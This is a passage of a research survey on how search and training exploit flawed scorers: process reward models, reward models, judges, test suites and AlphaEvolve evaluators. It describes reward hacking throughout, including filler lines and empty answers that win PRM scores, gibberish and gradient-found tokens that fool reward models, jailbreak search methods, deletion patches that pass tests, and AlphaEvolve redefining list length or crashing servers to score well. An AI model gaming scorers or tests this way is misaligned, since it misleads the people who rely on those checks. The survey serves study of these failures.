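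But 40 daps is the right answer, and the solution in another example, an arithmetic problem, also gets the right answer, though it keeps restating it. Both solutions do the task, so neither is an exploit in the strict sense. The high scores are arguably not even mistakes, because this PRM predicts whether a solution that continues from the current step will reach the right answer, and adding "And we're done!" to a correct result doesn't make that less likely.

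Padding could still do harm during a beam search. A filler line keeps the previous line's score, while a real step may score lower, so a padded solution can displace one that is still making progress. This plausibly links the examples to the falling accuracy, but Snell and colleagues don't report how often the search returned padded or very short solutions, or how many of those were wrong.

The most powerful search may have done worst for two reasons. First, looking ahead k steps multiplies the compute per candidate by k + 1, so with k = 3 a budget of 256 covers only 64 candidates. Second, lookahead is better at finding high PRM scores, including inaccurate ones. If the PRM overrates a certain kind of ending, lookahead can steer towards it from three steps away. Snell and colleagues mention both reasons, but they compared the methods at equal total compute, which can't separate them. A comparison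 with equal numbers of candidates would separate them better.

### Exploits, noise and pruned paths

A search that relies on a process reward model (PRM) can lose accuracy in several ways. If the PRM reliably overrates some kind of wrong solution, that is an exploit, and a larger search will find it more often. If the PRM's errors vary at random from one candidate to the next, a wrong solution can score highest by chance, but drawing more candidates won't normally make the average choice worse. Stepwise search can also prune every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. This can result from either kind of error, or from a PRM that underrates correct but unusual steps.

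Whether a scorer is too generous or too strict also matters when developers train a model against it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that models hacked the generous process verifiers, while the strict ones only weakened the training signal.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured pruning directly. They ran beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and compared it with repeated sampling, in which the model writes each solution separately from start to finish. They counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was correct, so an inflated score for a finished solution couldn't affect the result.

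When each method returned one solution, PRM-guided beam search was more than 20 points ahead on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems. When each returned 32 solutions, it was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH, even though it had the larger budget. It generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it returned.

To find the cause, they followed searches that kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step. A value model, which resembles a PRM but is trained only on whether final answers were right, scored the partial solutions. They had the language model complete each partial solution several times and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the search generated valid partial solutions at some step but kept none of them.

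This definition is loose. With the 16 completions used on MATH, a partial solution with only a 5% chance of success would count as valid 56% of the time, so some of the discarded paths were unlikely to succeed.

Another of their tests suggests that the errors weren't all independent. They replaced the top eight candidates with a nearly random draw, weighted slightly towards higher scores. This kept a valid path more often than the value model's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on problems from a difficulty level left out of training. A ranking with independent errors should do at least as well as chance. To do worse, the value model must have ranked valid paths below the others or given its highest scores to similar paths that failed together.

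Similar paths weaken a wide beam's main protection against scoring errors. Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that a wider beam helps because more scoring errors have to coincide before the search loses every good path. Independent errors are unlikely to coincide, but a single shared error can affect many similar paths at once. Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps partial solutions that score well and differ from one another. It improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average with the same model and PRM, so much of the loss can be avoided without a better scorer.

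Scores for unfinished solutions are also less reliable than scores for finished ones. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its associated PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy for five of their methods.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% |
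| Beam search, keeping four paths | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated many more tokens. Near the end of a solution, the PRM's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. The Monte Carlo search used only the scores of finished solutions, so it avoided the less reliable early scores. Greedy best-first search relied heavily on those early scores because it always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree.

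At least one of the eight sampled solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so even best-of-8 passed over many correct answers. Wei and colleagues describe the gap between learned PRMs and perfect checkers as persistent.

Cinquin and colleagues also tried a method that kept resampling each step until a higher PRM score seemed unlikely to justify more sampling. It pursued high scores more deliberately than the other methods, but its accuracy was 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on the settings. The tree searches also returned shorter solutions than best-of-8, as some of Snell and colleagues' searches did, but their accuracy was mostly similar to that of best-of-8. These results look more like noise than a serious exploit. The budgets were small, though, and the decline Snell and colleagues saw appeared only at larger ones.

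### Why harder problems still gained

Snell and colleagues sorted their problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. In the next two, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

Search guided by the same flawed PRM can lower accuracy on easy problems and raise it on hard ones. Suppose search triples the odds of a correct answer, but in 8% of runs the PRM overrates a wrong path and search follows it. If the model normally solves a problem 90% of the time, search lowers its accuracy to about 89%. If the model normally solves it 10% of the time, search raises its accuracy to 23%. Tripling the odds adds much more accuracy on the harder problem, and the flaw takes less away because most of the runs it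 affects would have been wrong anyway.

Best-of-n had another advantage on easy problems. Snell and colleagues combined the scores of solutions that reached the same answer, so many separate correct solutions could together outscore one overrated wrong solution. They also combined scores after beam search, but its final solutions may descend from a few early steps and share any errors in those steps.

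The pattern also appears without stepwise search. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with best-of-n, using a PRM and an outcome reward model, which is trained to score finished answers. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH by the dataset's difficulty levels.

| Method | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
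| Majority vote | 93% | 80% | 76% | 61% | 37% |
| Best-of-n, outcome reward model | 86% | 72% | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| Best-of-n, PRM | 79% | 71% | 71% | 60% | 46% |

Selection by the PRM scored 14 points lower than majority voting at the easiest level and 9 points higher at the hardest. Best-of-n doesn't prune partial solutions, so wrong finished solutions must have outscored correct ones. Noise could explain this, because a majority vote averages over many solutions while best-of-n depends on a single top score. In another experiment, accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples even though further samples kept producing correct answers to more problems. This plateau could also occur without an exploit.

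Yu and colleagues seem to contradict the finding about hard problems. With 32 solutions from DeepSeekMath, PRM-guided search scored 12 points below repeated sampling at MATH's easiest level and 38 points below at the hardest. But they counted a problem as solved if any solution was right, which may favor repeated sampling on hard problems, since 32 separate attempts may well include one success, while the solutions from a beam search may all share an early mistake. When each method returned only one solution, search scored higher at every level.

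The better method for hard problems therefore depends partly on whether something can check the answers afterwards. A perfect checker could find the one success among 32 separate attempts, which favours repeated sampling. If the PRM also has to choose the final answer, beam search may do better.

### Where the overrated answers lie

For each problem, Li and colleagues also found the highest-scoring wrong answer and counted how many of the 128 samples gave it. The count was usually below three, and common wrong answers rarely scored highest. They conclude that reward models perform poorly on answers unlike those in their training data.

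If that is right, the prior helps, because the worst errors involve answers that the model seldom gives. But these searches can easily find an answer that appears once or twice in 128 samples. Stepwise selection can find even rarer ones, because its effect compounds from step to step.

The count may also exaggerate how much reward models favour rare answers. Suppose a model gives 25 different wrong answers once each and another wrong answer 15 times. A scorer that rated solutions at random would rank one of the rare answers first 62.5% of the time. We would need to compare the count with a baseline like this to know whether the reward model scores rare answers higher because they are rare.

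Their experiments with temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied when raised, are more persuasive. As the temperature rose, best-of-n became less accurate. The accuracy of majority voting and the share of problems with at least one correct sample changed little except at high temperatures. The model could still find the right answers, but the reward models had more trouble picking them out among more varied mistakes.

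Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer should largely fix errors caused by rare answers, since an answer that appears once can't build up a large total. With the outcome reward model, this raised accuracy on MATH from 65% to 67% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 47% to 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the PRM, accuracy fell from 61% to 60% for Qwen and stayed at 62% for Llama. Some of the PRM's errors therefore probably involve wrong answers that the model gives often, which the prior doesn't protect against.

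The proposer also affects these errors. Li and colleagues used the same PRM, built on a Qwen model, with both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama. With Qwen2.5-3B, beam search reached 73% on MATH and best-of-n reached 61%. With Llama, beam search reached 56% and best-of-n reached 62%. Perhaps the PRM judges steps more accurately when a related model wrote them, but two models are too few to establish this.

Snell and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its own answers. The PRM they had trained on the original model's solutions worked less well on the revised ones. Both versions wrote ordinary mathematical prose, so staying close to human text evidently isn't enough, and the PRM also has to be accurate on the kinds of solutions written by the particular model it scores.

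### The model's own probabilities as a scorer

If the prior keeps search near sensible solutions, the model's own probabilities might be a good way to score them. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, using 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. The search extended each of k paths with k continuations, then kept the k highest-scoring of the resulting k² candidates.

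One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, with lower values counting as better. The other was Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on mathematics. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the beam widened from one path to four.

| Model | Perplexity | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

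Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast by the amount of noise in the scores. In their model, one of n candidates is right, its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and every score has a random error with standard deviation σ. Luck alone raises the best score among the wrong candidates by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This exceeds the right candidate's advantage once n is greater than

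1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, the limit is fewer than three candidates. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is about 16, the number that a beam of width four generates at each step.

Noise of this kind can't make selection worse than choosing at random, as in the earlier examples of the optimizer's curse. If perplexity scoring really made Llama and Mistral less accurate, it must have favoured worse steps.

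Perplexity could well do that, because it rewards predictable text, including repetition and stock phrases. The essay that repeats "good" to the end has the same problem. But the evidence is inconclusive, since both declines are less than 1.5 times their combined standard errors. Among Mistral's answers to biology questions, the top two candidates had almost the same score in 44% of selections. Choices that close are nearly random, which would leave accuracy roughly unchanged, as it was for Qwen.

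The PRM results show no exploit and no decline, but Dalal and colleagues tested searches no more than four paths wide, so the results can't rule out a decline like the one Snell and colleagues found at larger budgets.

The model's probabilities may be more useful as a filter than as a score to maximize. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that ranks partial solutions by the model's probabilities, estimated from samples, and uses a reward model only to score finished solutions. Rare continuations that are sampled by chance can displace the right one. If the model writes the right next token 2% of the time, the search can lose the right path at least half the time, even with 156 samples at each step.

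Discarding continuations that appear too rarely reduces the number of samples needed. Without this filter, the number can grow with the square of the right token's rarity, so a token half as common can require four times as many samples, compared with about twice as many when the filter is used.

However, the proof assumes that the right path has a higher probability, averaged over its steps, than any alternative. Without that assumption, a search that keeps a single path can discard the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The filter is therefore most dependable when the model already favours the right answer and search is least needed.

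### How the three views read the results

Beam search's falling accuracy on easy problems is the closest parallel to the old exploits and supports the view that they carry over. Tian and colleagues' planner similarly lost working plans as it kept searching for a lower predicted cost. But the proposer also matters, because the same PRM affected Qwen and Llama differently.

Most of the failures were mild, which gives some support to the view that the prior keeps search near intended solutions. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search stayed within two points of best-of-8 in Cinquin and colleagues' tests. The strangest outputs that Snell and colleagues describe are readable filler and very short solutions, unlike the strings that token-by-token attacks on PRMs can produce when they ignore the model's probabilities. But this view also predicts that exploits will be rare on clear tasks that the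 model can solve as intended. Easy mathematics problems are such tasks, and beam search lost accuracy on them as its budget grew. If exploits caused that loss, as Snell and colleagues suspect, the prediction was wrong.

The filler lines also fit the view that pretraining is itself a source of exploits. People often end a worked solution with "And we're done!", so a language model readily writes such lines, while random changes to text would almost never produce them. But the evidence is thin, because there are few printed examples and at least two of them reach the right answer. A model can also pad its solutions without understanding the scorer. A better test would be to tell the model that a PRM will grade each step, then check whether it starts writing steps to raise its PRM score.

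## Gradient-based token search as a case without the prior

The searches in the previous section scored only text that a language model had written. Their failures were mostly mild, either because PRMs have few serious flaws or because the prior kept the searches away from those flaws. Gradient-based token search helps separate these explanations. It builds a sequence by choosing each token for its effect on the score, regardless of how likely a language model would be to write the result. This off-prior search can therefore reach text that a language model would almost never produce.

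### How gradients choose tokens

PRMs, reward models and judges are neural networks. A program with access to a network's weights can calculate the gradient of the score, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each number of the input. The network represents every token as a list of numbers. Let e(a) be the list for the current token at some position, e(b) the list for a possible replacement, and g the gradient at that position. Swapping a for b should change the score by roughly

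g · (e(b) − e(a))

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the program can rank about 2.6 million possible swaps without scoring each one.

The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a swap is a large one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, therefore used the gradient only to shortlist replacements. Their program measured the actual effect of a random selection from the shortlists, kept the best swap, recalculated the gradient and repeated. They developed this method, called greedy coordinate gradient, to make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse. The same procedure can raise the grade a scorer gives.

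Gradient-based token search, like the old evolutionary systems, makes small changes and keeps those that help. But it uses the gradient to identify promising changes in advance, whereas mutation finds helpful ones only by trial and error. The results are often nonsensical because the search is not rewarded for preserving grammar, as *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) explains.

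### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Searching without a prior can find sensible answers, as it did in one complete search of a small space. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One of the models, built on Google's Gemma 2, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, including code fragments and emoji. Its highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder".

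For longer answers, they ran a gradient-based search on the same model. The search for an answer naming the best thing ever started from a row of x's and ended at an ungrammatical string that included "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!". Strings of programming terms received very low scores. Reward models are usually built from pretrained language models, so their scores may still carry some information about what an answer looks like, even when the search method uses none.

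Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found much larger errors in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, but replaced each token it wrote with another, using a fixed random table, before scoring the text. This turned ordinary sentences into gibberish, so the language model's prior no longer favoured readable text. The method needed only the reward model's scores, not its gradients.

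The main target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. On average, it scored random tokens at −3.4 and GPT-5's answers at 17.5. The scrambled text started at −18.2 and reached 43.8 after training, when all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. The reward model evidently gives most nonsense low scores, so testing it on random strings would not have revealed the problem.

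In another version of the attack, the gibberish scored about 7 after 1,792 tokens and over 30 after all 2,048. Its shortest opening passages scored below zero, so a beam search that graded unfinished answers would probably have discarded it early, even without a prior against gibberish.

These results support the view that a prior can keep a search from exploiting scoring errors. Very large errors exist in text that a language model would almost never write, so sampling a few thousand ordinary answers won't find them.

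### Edited solutions, added tokens and training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs in three ways, putting more pressure on the scorer each time. They used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

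The first test used no search. GPT-4o edited thousands of existing solutions, using eight kinds of edit. Four kinds, such as rewording, left the mathematics unchanged, and scores from the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed by at most 0.04 on average. The other four should have lowered the scores sharply, but often did not.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen-7B | Average change, Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
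| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as better than the other PRM at detecting an unrelated question, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Even without a search for high scores, both PRMs missed many serious errors in fluent text.

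The researchers next searched for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They started with a weighted blend of all tokens at each position and used gradients to adjust the weights, instead of swapping tokens one at a time. Over 1,000 rounds, a growing penalty on blends pushed each position towards a single token. They then added the resulting tokens to eight solutions to 2025 problems.

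| PRM | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 2025 problems, no added tokens | 2025 problems, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The search raised the smaller Skywork PRM's score almost to the maximum, and the same tokens worked nearly as well on new problems. The larger Skywork PRM's score rose only slightly, to a peak of 0.352 with 50 tokens. The Qwen PRM's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 tokens, although the search was designed to raise it.

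The tokens that fooled the smaller PRM were typically formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A search without a prior therefore found words that are common in human mathematics, similar to the filler lines that Snell and colleagues found with beam search. But a model would rarely write a hundred such tokens in a row after finishing a solution, and a single token raised the score by only 0.05. We can't infer from this result how much a natural closing paragraph with a few of these words would raise the score.

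The researchers also optimized a single list of numbers that didn't have to match any real token. Adding it alone raised the smaller PRM's score substantially. No language model can write such an input, so this kind of attack makes a search over text look more vulnerable than it is.

In the last test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on the 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They summarize the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

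The model trained against the Qwen PRM ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so a PRM that penalizes mistakes does not lower its score. The exploit worked because the PRM did not check whether the solution reached an answer.

The model trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of its reward came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so about 43% of the gain depended on the wording. Accuracy on the training problems hardly improved, so the remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning. Some of it may come from content that only looks like progress.

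### Why the Qwen PRM resisted only one attack

The Qwen PRM withstood a search for adversarial tokens but gave a perfect score to an almost empty answer. Resistance to search without a language model's prior is therefore poor evidence that a scorer will resist fluent text. The reverse is also true, since the Skywork reward model ranked high on a benchmark but gave high scores to gibberish.

However, the two attacks on the Qwen PRM differed in more than fluency. The token search had to keep the flawed solution and could only insert tokens between the question and that solution. Because the total was the lowest score of any step, those tokens had to raise the score of every flawed step. The trained model could omit those steps. A search without the prior might also have scored highly if it had been free to replace the whole answer.

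The token search may also have been weak, since it failed to find even a harmless insertion. Such an insertion would probably have left the score near 0.658, because adding redundant words to solutions had changed this PRM's scores by only 0.01 on average. Zou and colleagues had earlier compared their method with one that also used blends of tokens. On a chat model, their method produced the exact output they wanted 88% of the time, and the blending method never did.

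Greedy coordinate gradient isn't always the stronger method either. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found it less effective against a language-model judge than trying English words one at a time and keeping the best. A scorer that withstands one kind of search may therefore fail against another. The evidence from Tiwari and colleagues is particularly limited here because they optimized on eight solutions with one random seed.

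Before the attack, the Qwen PRM gave eight flawed solutions an average score of 0.658, higher than anything the search achieved by adding tokens. That initial score may matter more for ordinary search. If correct solutions don't score much higher, best-of-n can select wrong answers that contain no unusual text.

The fluent exploits, however, came from training, which changed the model's weights, so they don't show that a search over the original model would find the same answers. Best-of-n could return the empty sentence only if the model stopped after its opening line in at least one sample. Snell and colleagues found solutions of only one or two steps when searching a fixed model, so search can also produce very short answers. A developer could block the empty sentence by rejecting any solution without a final answer, but that wouldn't stop the elaborate wrong solutions that Skywork rewarded.

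### What perplexity filters catch

A perplexity filter offers a rough way to find out how many of a scorer's errors are off-prior. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p)

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The filter rejects text with a perplexity above some limit. If most exploits disappear, the scorer's errors lie mainly in text that a language model would seldom write. Any that remain are more likely to turn up in a search over language-model outputs.

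*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) compared the perplexity of strings that made judges accept wrong answers. Strings from a gradient-based search had perplexities of a million to a hundred million, while strings from a beam search through a judge's own likely continuations had perplexities between 1 and 100. These ranges describe only the lowest-perplexity string of each type for each question, so other strings could have higher perplexities.

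A three-token string with a perplexity of P has a probability of 1/P³. The gradient-based strings were three tokens long and had probabilities between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻²⁴. A filter can easily catch them, but best-of-n would almost certainly never produce one, even with millions of draws. By contrast, a string of the same length with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in a thousand, so a hundred draws would have about a 10% chance of including it.

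The gap exists partly because the researchers' gradient-based search did not favor natural text. Adding fluency to the objective gives a fairer test. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that gradient-based search against chat models then had trouble finding attacks that were both fluent and effective, and only 20% of attacks got past a filter that checked text in short windows. This suggests that most of the exploits within reach of that search were off-prior. The filter also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

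*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found less protection in a toy task. Perplexity perfectly separated ordinary prompts from attacks optimized without regard to fluency. But when the search also optimized for low perplexity, the attacks had much lower perplexity than natural text, so a filter with only an upper limit would accept them.

Raina and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on phrases that raise judges' scores. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were attacks with the share of attacks that were flagged. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. Half of the texts contained an attack, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67.

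Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a summary, which helps explain the modest result. Suppose an ordinary summary has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 20. Adding four tokens, each with a probability of about six in a million, raises its perplexity only to about 28. Many ordinary summaries may vary by that much. Checking short windows reduces this problem, but it can't help when the added words are ordinary.

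The share of errors that a filter can remove also varies widely between scorers. Li, Wu and Liu took strings found on other model families and removed every one that contained special formatting markers, role names, or words such as "answer" and "yes". Before filtering, at least one string fooled Omni-Judge on 30.4% of wrong answers, compared with 1.4% afterward. For a judge based on Qwen3-30B, the figure fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. The strings replaced the whole answer, so these are worst-case figures. The filter also removed some ordinary words, so it doesn't measure exactly how many errors are off-prior. Still, Omni-Judge's errors depended mostly on material that a developer could strip out, while the Qwen judge also accepted ordinary text.

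Checking for unusual scores has a similar weakness. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered chains of reasoning, for example by adding steps, then tested a defence that withheld judgment when a PRM's score looked abnormal. The defence detected almost nothing, because the altered chains scored within the range of unaltered ones. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found would have been much easier to catch, since its average score was more than twice that of GPT-5's answers.

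## Test suites and program evaluators, searched with and without a learned prior

Programmers used test suites and evaluation programs as scorers long before language models could write code. These scorers allow the closest thing to a controlled comparison between old and new search, because random mutation and language models have both been used to search for programs that satisfy them. The older systems were mostly built to repair faulty software. The newer ones include language models that write patches and systems such as AlphaEvolve that evolve whole programs.

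### Repair by mutation and deletion

GenProg, the best known of the older repair tools, starts with a program that fails some of the tests in its test suite. It makes random changes, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and runs the tests on each variant. Variants that pass more tests become parents of the next generation, and the search stops when one passes every test. GenProg has no model of what a good fix looks like. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues published a study of GenProg whose title included the claim "Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each".

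In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They call a patch plausible if it gives the right output for every input in the test suite, which doesn't guarantee that it fixes the bug. The overwhelming majority of the reported patches were incorrect, and most weren't even plausible. The tools had accepted the implausible ones because the software that evaluated the patches contained errors.

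Qi and colleagues showed that most of the accepted patches had the same effect as a single change that deletes functionality. For example, if a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of image, and the test for this bug checks only that the program doesn't crash, removing the code that opens such images makes the test pass. No other test fails unless it needs to open an image of that kind.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that only deletes functionality. By their count, it produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems, and at least as many plausible ones. GenProg's mutation and breeding had therefore added little to what deletion alone could do. This is good evidence for the carry-over view when the search has no learned prior for sensible code, because the gaps in the tests largely determined what the search found, and the method of generating candidates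 hardly mattered.

### Ranking patches by a model of human fixes

A richer set of candidates doesn't solve this problem by itself. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) analysed 1,104 search spaces from sixteen configurations of two later repair tools, SPR and Prophet, and ran the tools 768 times. A search space typically contained at most one correct patch for a bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common.

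If a tool returns the first patch that passes, the order in which it tries them decides the outcome. Suppose a search space contains one correct patch and 500 wrong ones that pass. In random order, the correct patch comes first about 0.2% of the time. If the tool is w times as likely to try the correct patch next as any particular wrong one, the correct patch comes first with probability

w/(w + 500)

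This is about 17% for w = 100 and 50% for w = 500. The tests don't affect the choice, because all 501 patches pass. The table of stored answers in the sorting task followed the same rule.

Prophet gets a preference of this kind from a probabilistic model of correct code, which it learns from patches that people wrote for open-source projects (Long and Rinard, *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*). For a new bug, Prophet generates candidate patches, ranks them by the model's estimate of how likely they are to be correct, and then tests them. According to an early report, *Prophet* (2015), it produced correct patches for 15 of 69 real bugs, compared with 11 for the previous best tool, which ranked its candidates by hand-written rules.

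The result suggests that a learned prior helps when a test suite doesn't distinguish right patches from wrong ones, but the difference is small and could be due to chance. Even if Prophet fixed every bug that the other tool fixed and four more, there would be a one in sixteen chance of all four going to Prophet if the tools were equally good.

Prophet also tests only half of what a language model's prior might do, because it learned to rank patches but not to write them. It could rank a sensible fix above a deletion, as the second view predicts, but it could not produce an exploit that its rules for generating patches left out. Testing the third view, that pretraining supplies exploits of its own, requires a proposer that can write any patch.

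### Patches by language models

Judging by the published figures, a language model's passing patches are wrong less often than GenProg's were. The UTBoost figures given earlier imply about four wrong passing patches for every ten correct ones in one version of SWE-bench, and about two in another. In the search spaces that Long and Rinard analysed, wrong passing patches outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one or more.

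The gap is large enough that the prior probably explains much of it, but the comparison isn't controlled. The studies used different bugs and tests, and Long and Rinard counted the patches in a search space, while UTBoost counted the patches that systems submitted. UTBoost added tests only where it judged the original suite inadequate, so its figures may not hold for a benchmark as a whole. The added tests may also miss errors, which would make the true share of wrong patches higher.

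The two kinds of patch also went through different amounts of selection. GenProg ran the tests on every variant and kept searching until one passed. A coding agent on SWE-bench usually submits one patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. Its error rate therefore reflects a single attempt, and the rate could be higher for a search that used the grading tests to score its candidates.

Suppose there are 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. On each attempt at an easy bug, the model has a 50% chance of writing a correct patch and a 5% chance of writing a wrong patch that passes the tests. For a hard bug, those rates are 0.1% and 1%. With one attempt per bug, about 56 patches pass and 11% of them are wrong. With up to 200 attempts per bug, stopping at the first patch that passes, about 189 patches pass and 48% of them are wrong. The chance that a passing patch is wrong stays the same for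 each bug, but the extra attempts mostly add passing patches for hard bugs, where that chance is about 91%.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as failure. A maintainer may reject a patch that fixes the bug but is hard to read or changes unrelated code. The share of unmergeable patches is therefore usually higher than the share of wrong ones, and neither share measures the rate of exploits.

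### Cheating in AlphaEvolve runs

Exploits are easier to see in program search, where an evaluator scores each program and the search runs for many rounds. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was cheap, unreliable language models used within an experiment.

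The case they describe most fully was the first problem they attempted. The aim was to find a function f that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. The numerator is the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

for any shift t between 0 and 1, and the denominator is the square of the total area under |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Sooner or later, the search always arrived at a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

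Numerical integration usually samples a function at a limited number of points, so it can misjudge the area of a narrow spike. A spike with a height of 1,000 and a width of 0.0001 has a true area of 0.1. If the samples are 0.01 apart and one of them lands on the spike, a simple method computes its area as 10. If the spike falls between two samples, the method computes an area of 0. A function with many well-placed spikes can therefore have a large computed numerator and a small computed denominator.

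This resembles Feldt's overflow much more than a shortcut a programmer might take. It also counts against the second view's prediction that language-model exploits will be readable and familiar. The pretrained prior did not keep this search near sensible functions, perhaps because hundreds of small edits, each raising the score, can produce a function the model would never write at the start.

Other AlphaEvolve exploits depended on knowledge of programming. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". Python's standard length function uses a method defined by the list's type, so a program can define a type of list that returns any length. If a problem rewards large collections of points, such a list could hold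 ten points and return a length of a thousand.

AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but this exploit changed what one of the evaluator's instructions does without editing the evaluator's code. Like the equality trick described earlier, it works only when several parts are in place.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler exploit. The Google DeepMind researchers were building probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompt that generated test attacks. In early runs, it sometimes made the attacks so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, so a crash scored well. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing response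 as a failed attack. They say surprising failures like this were common.

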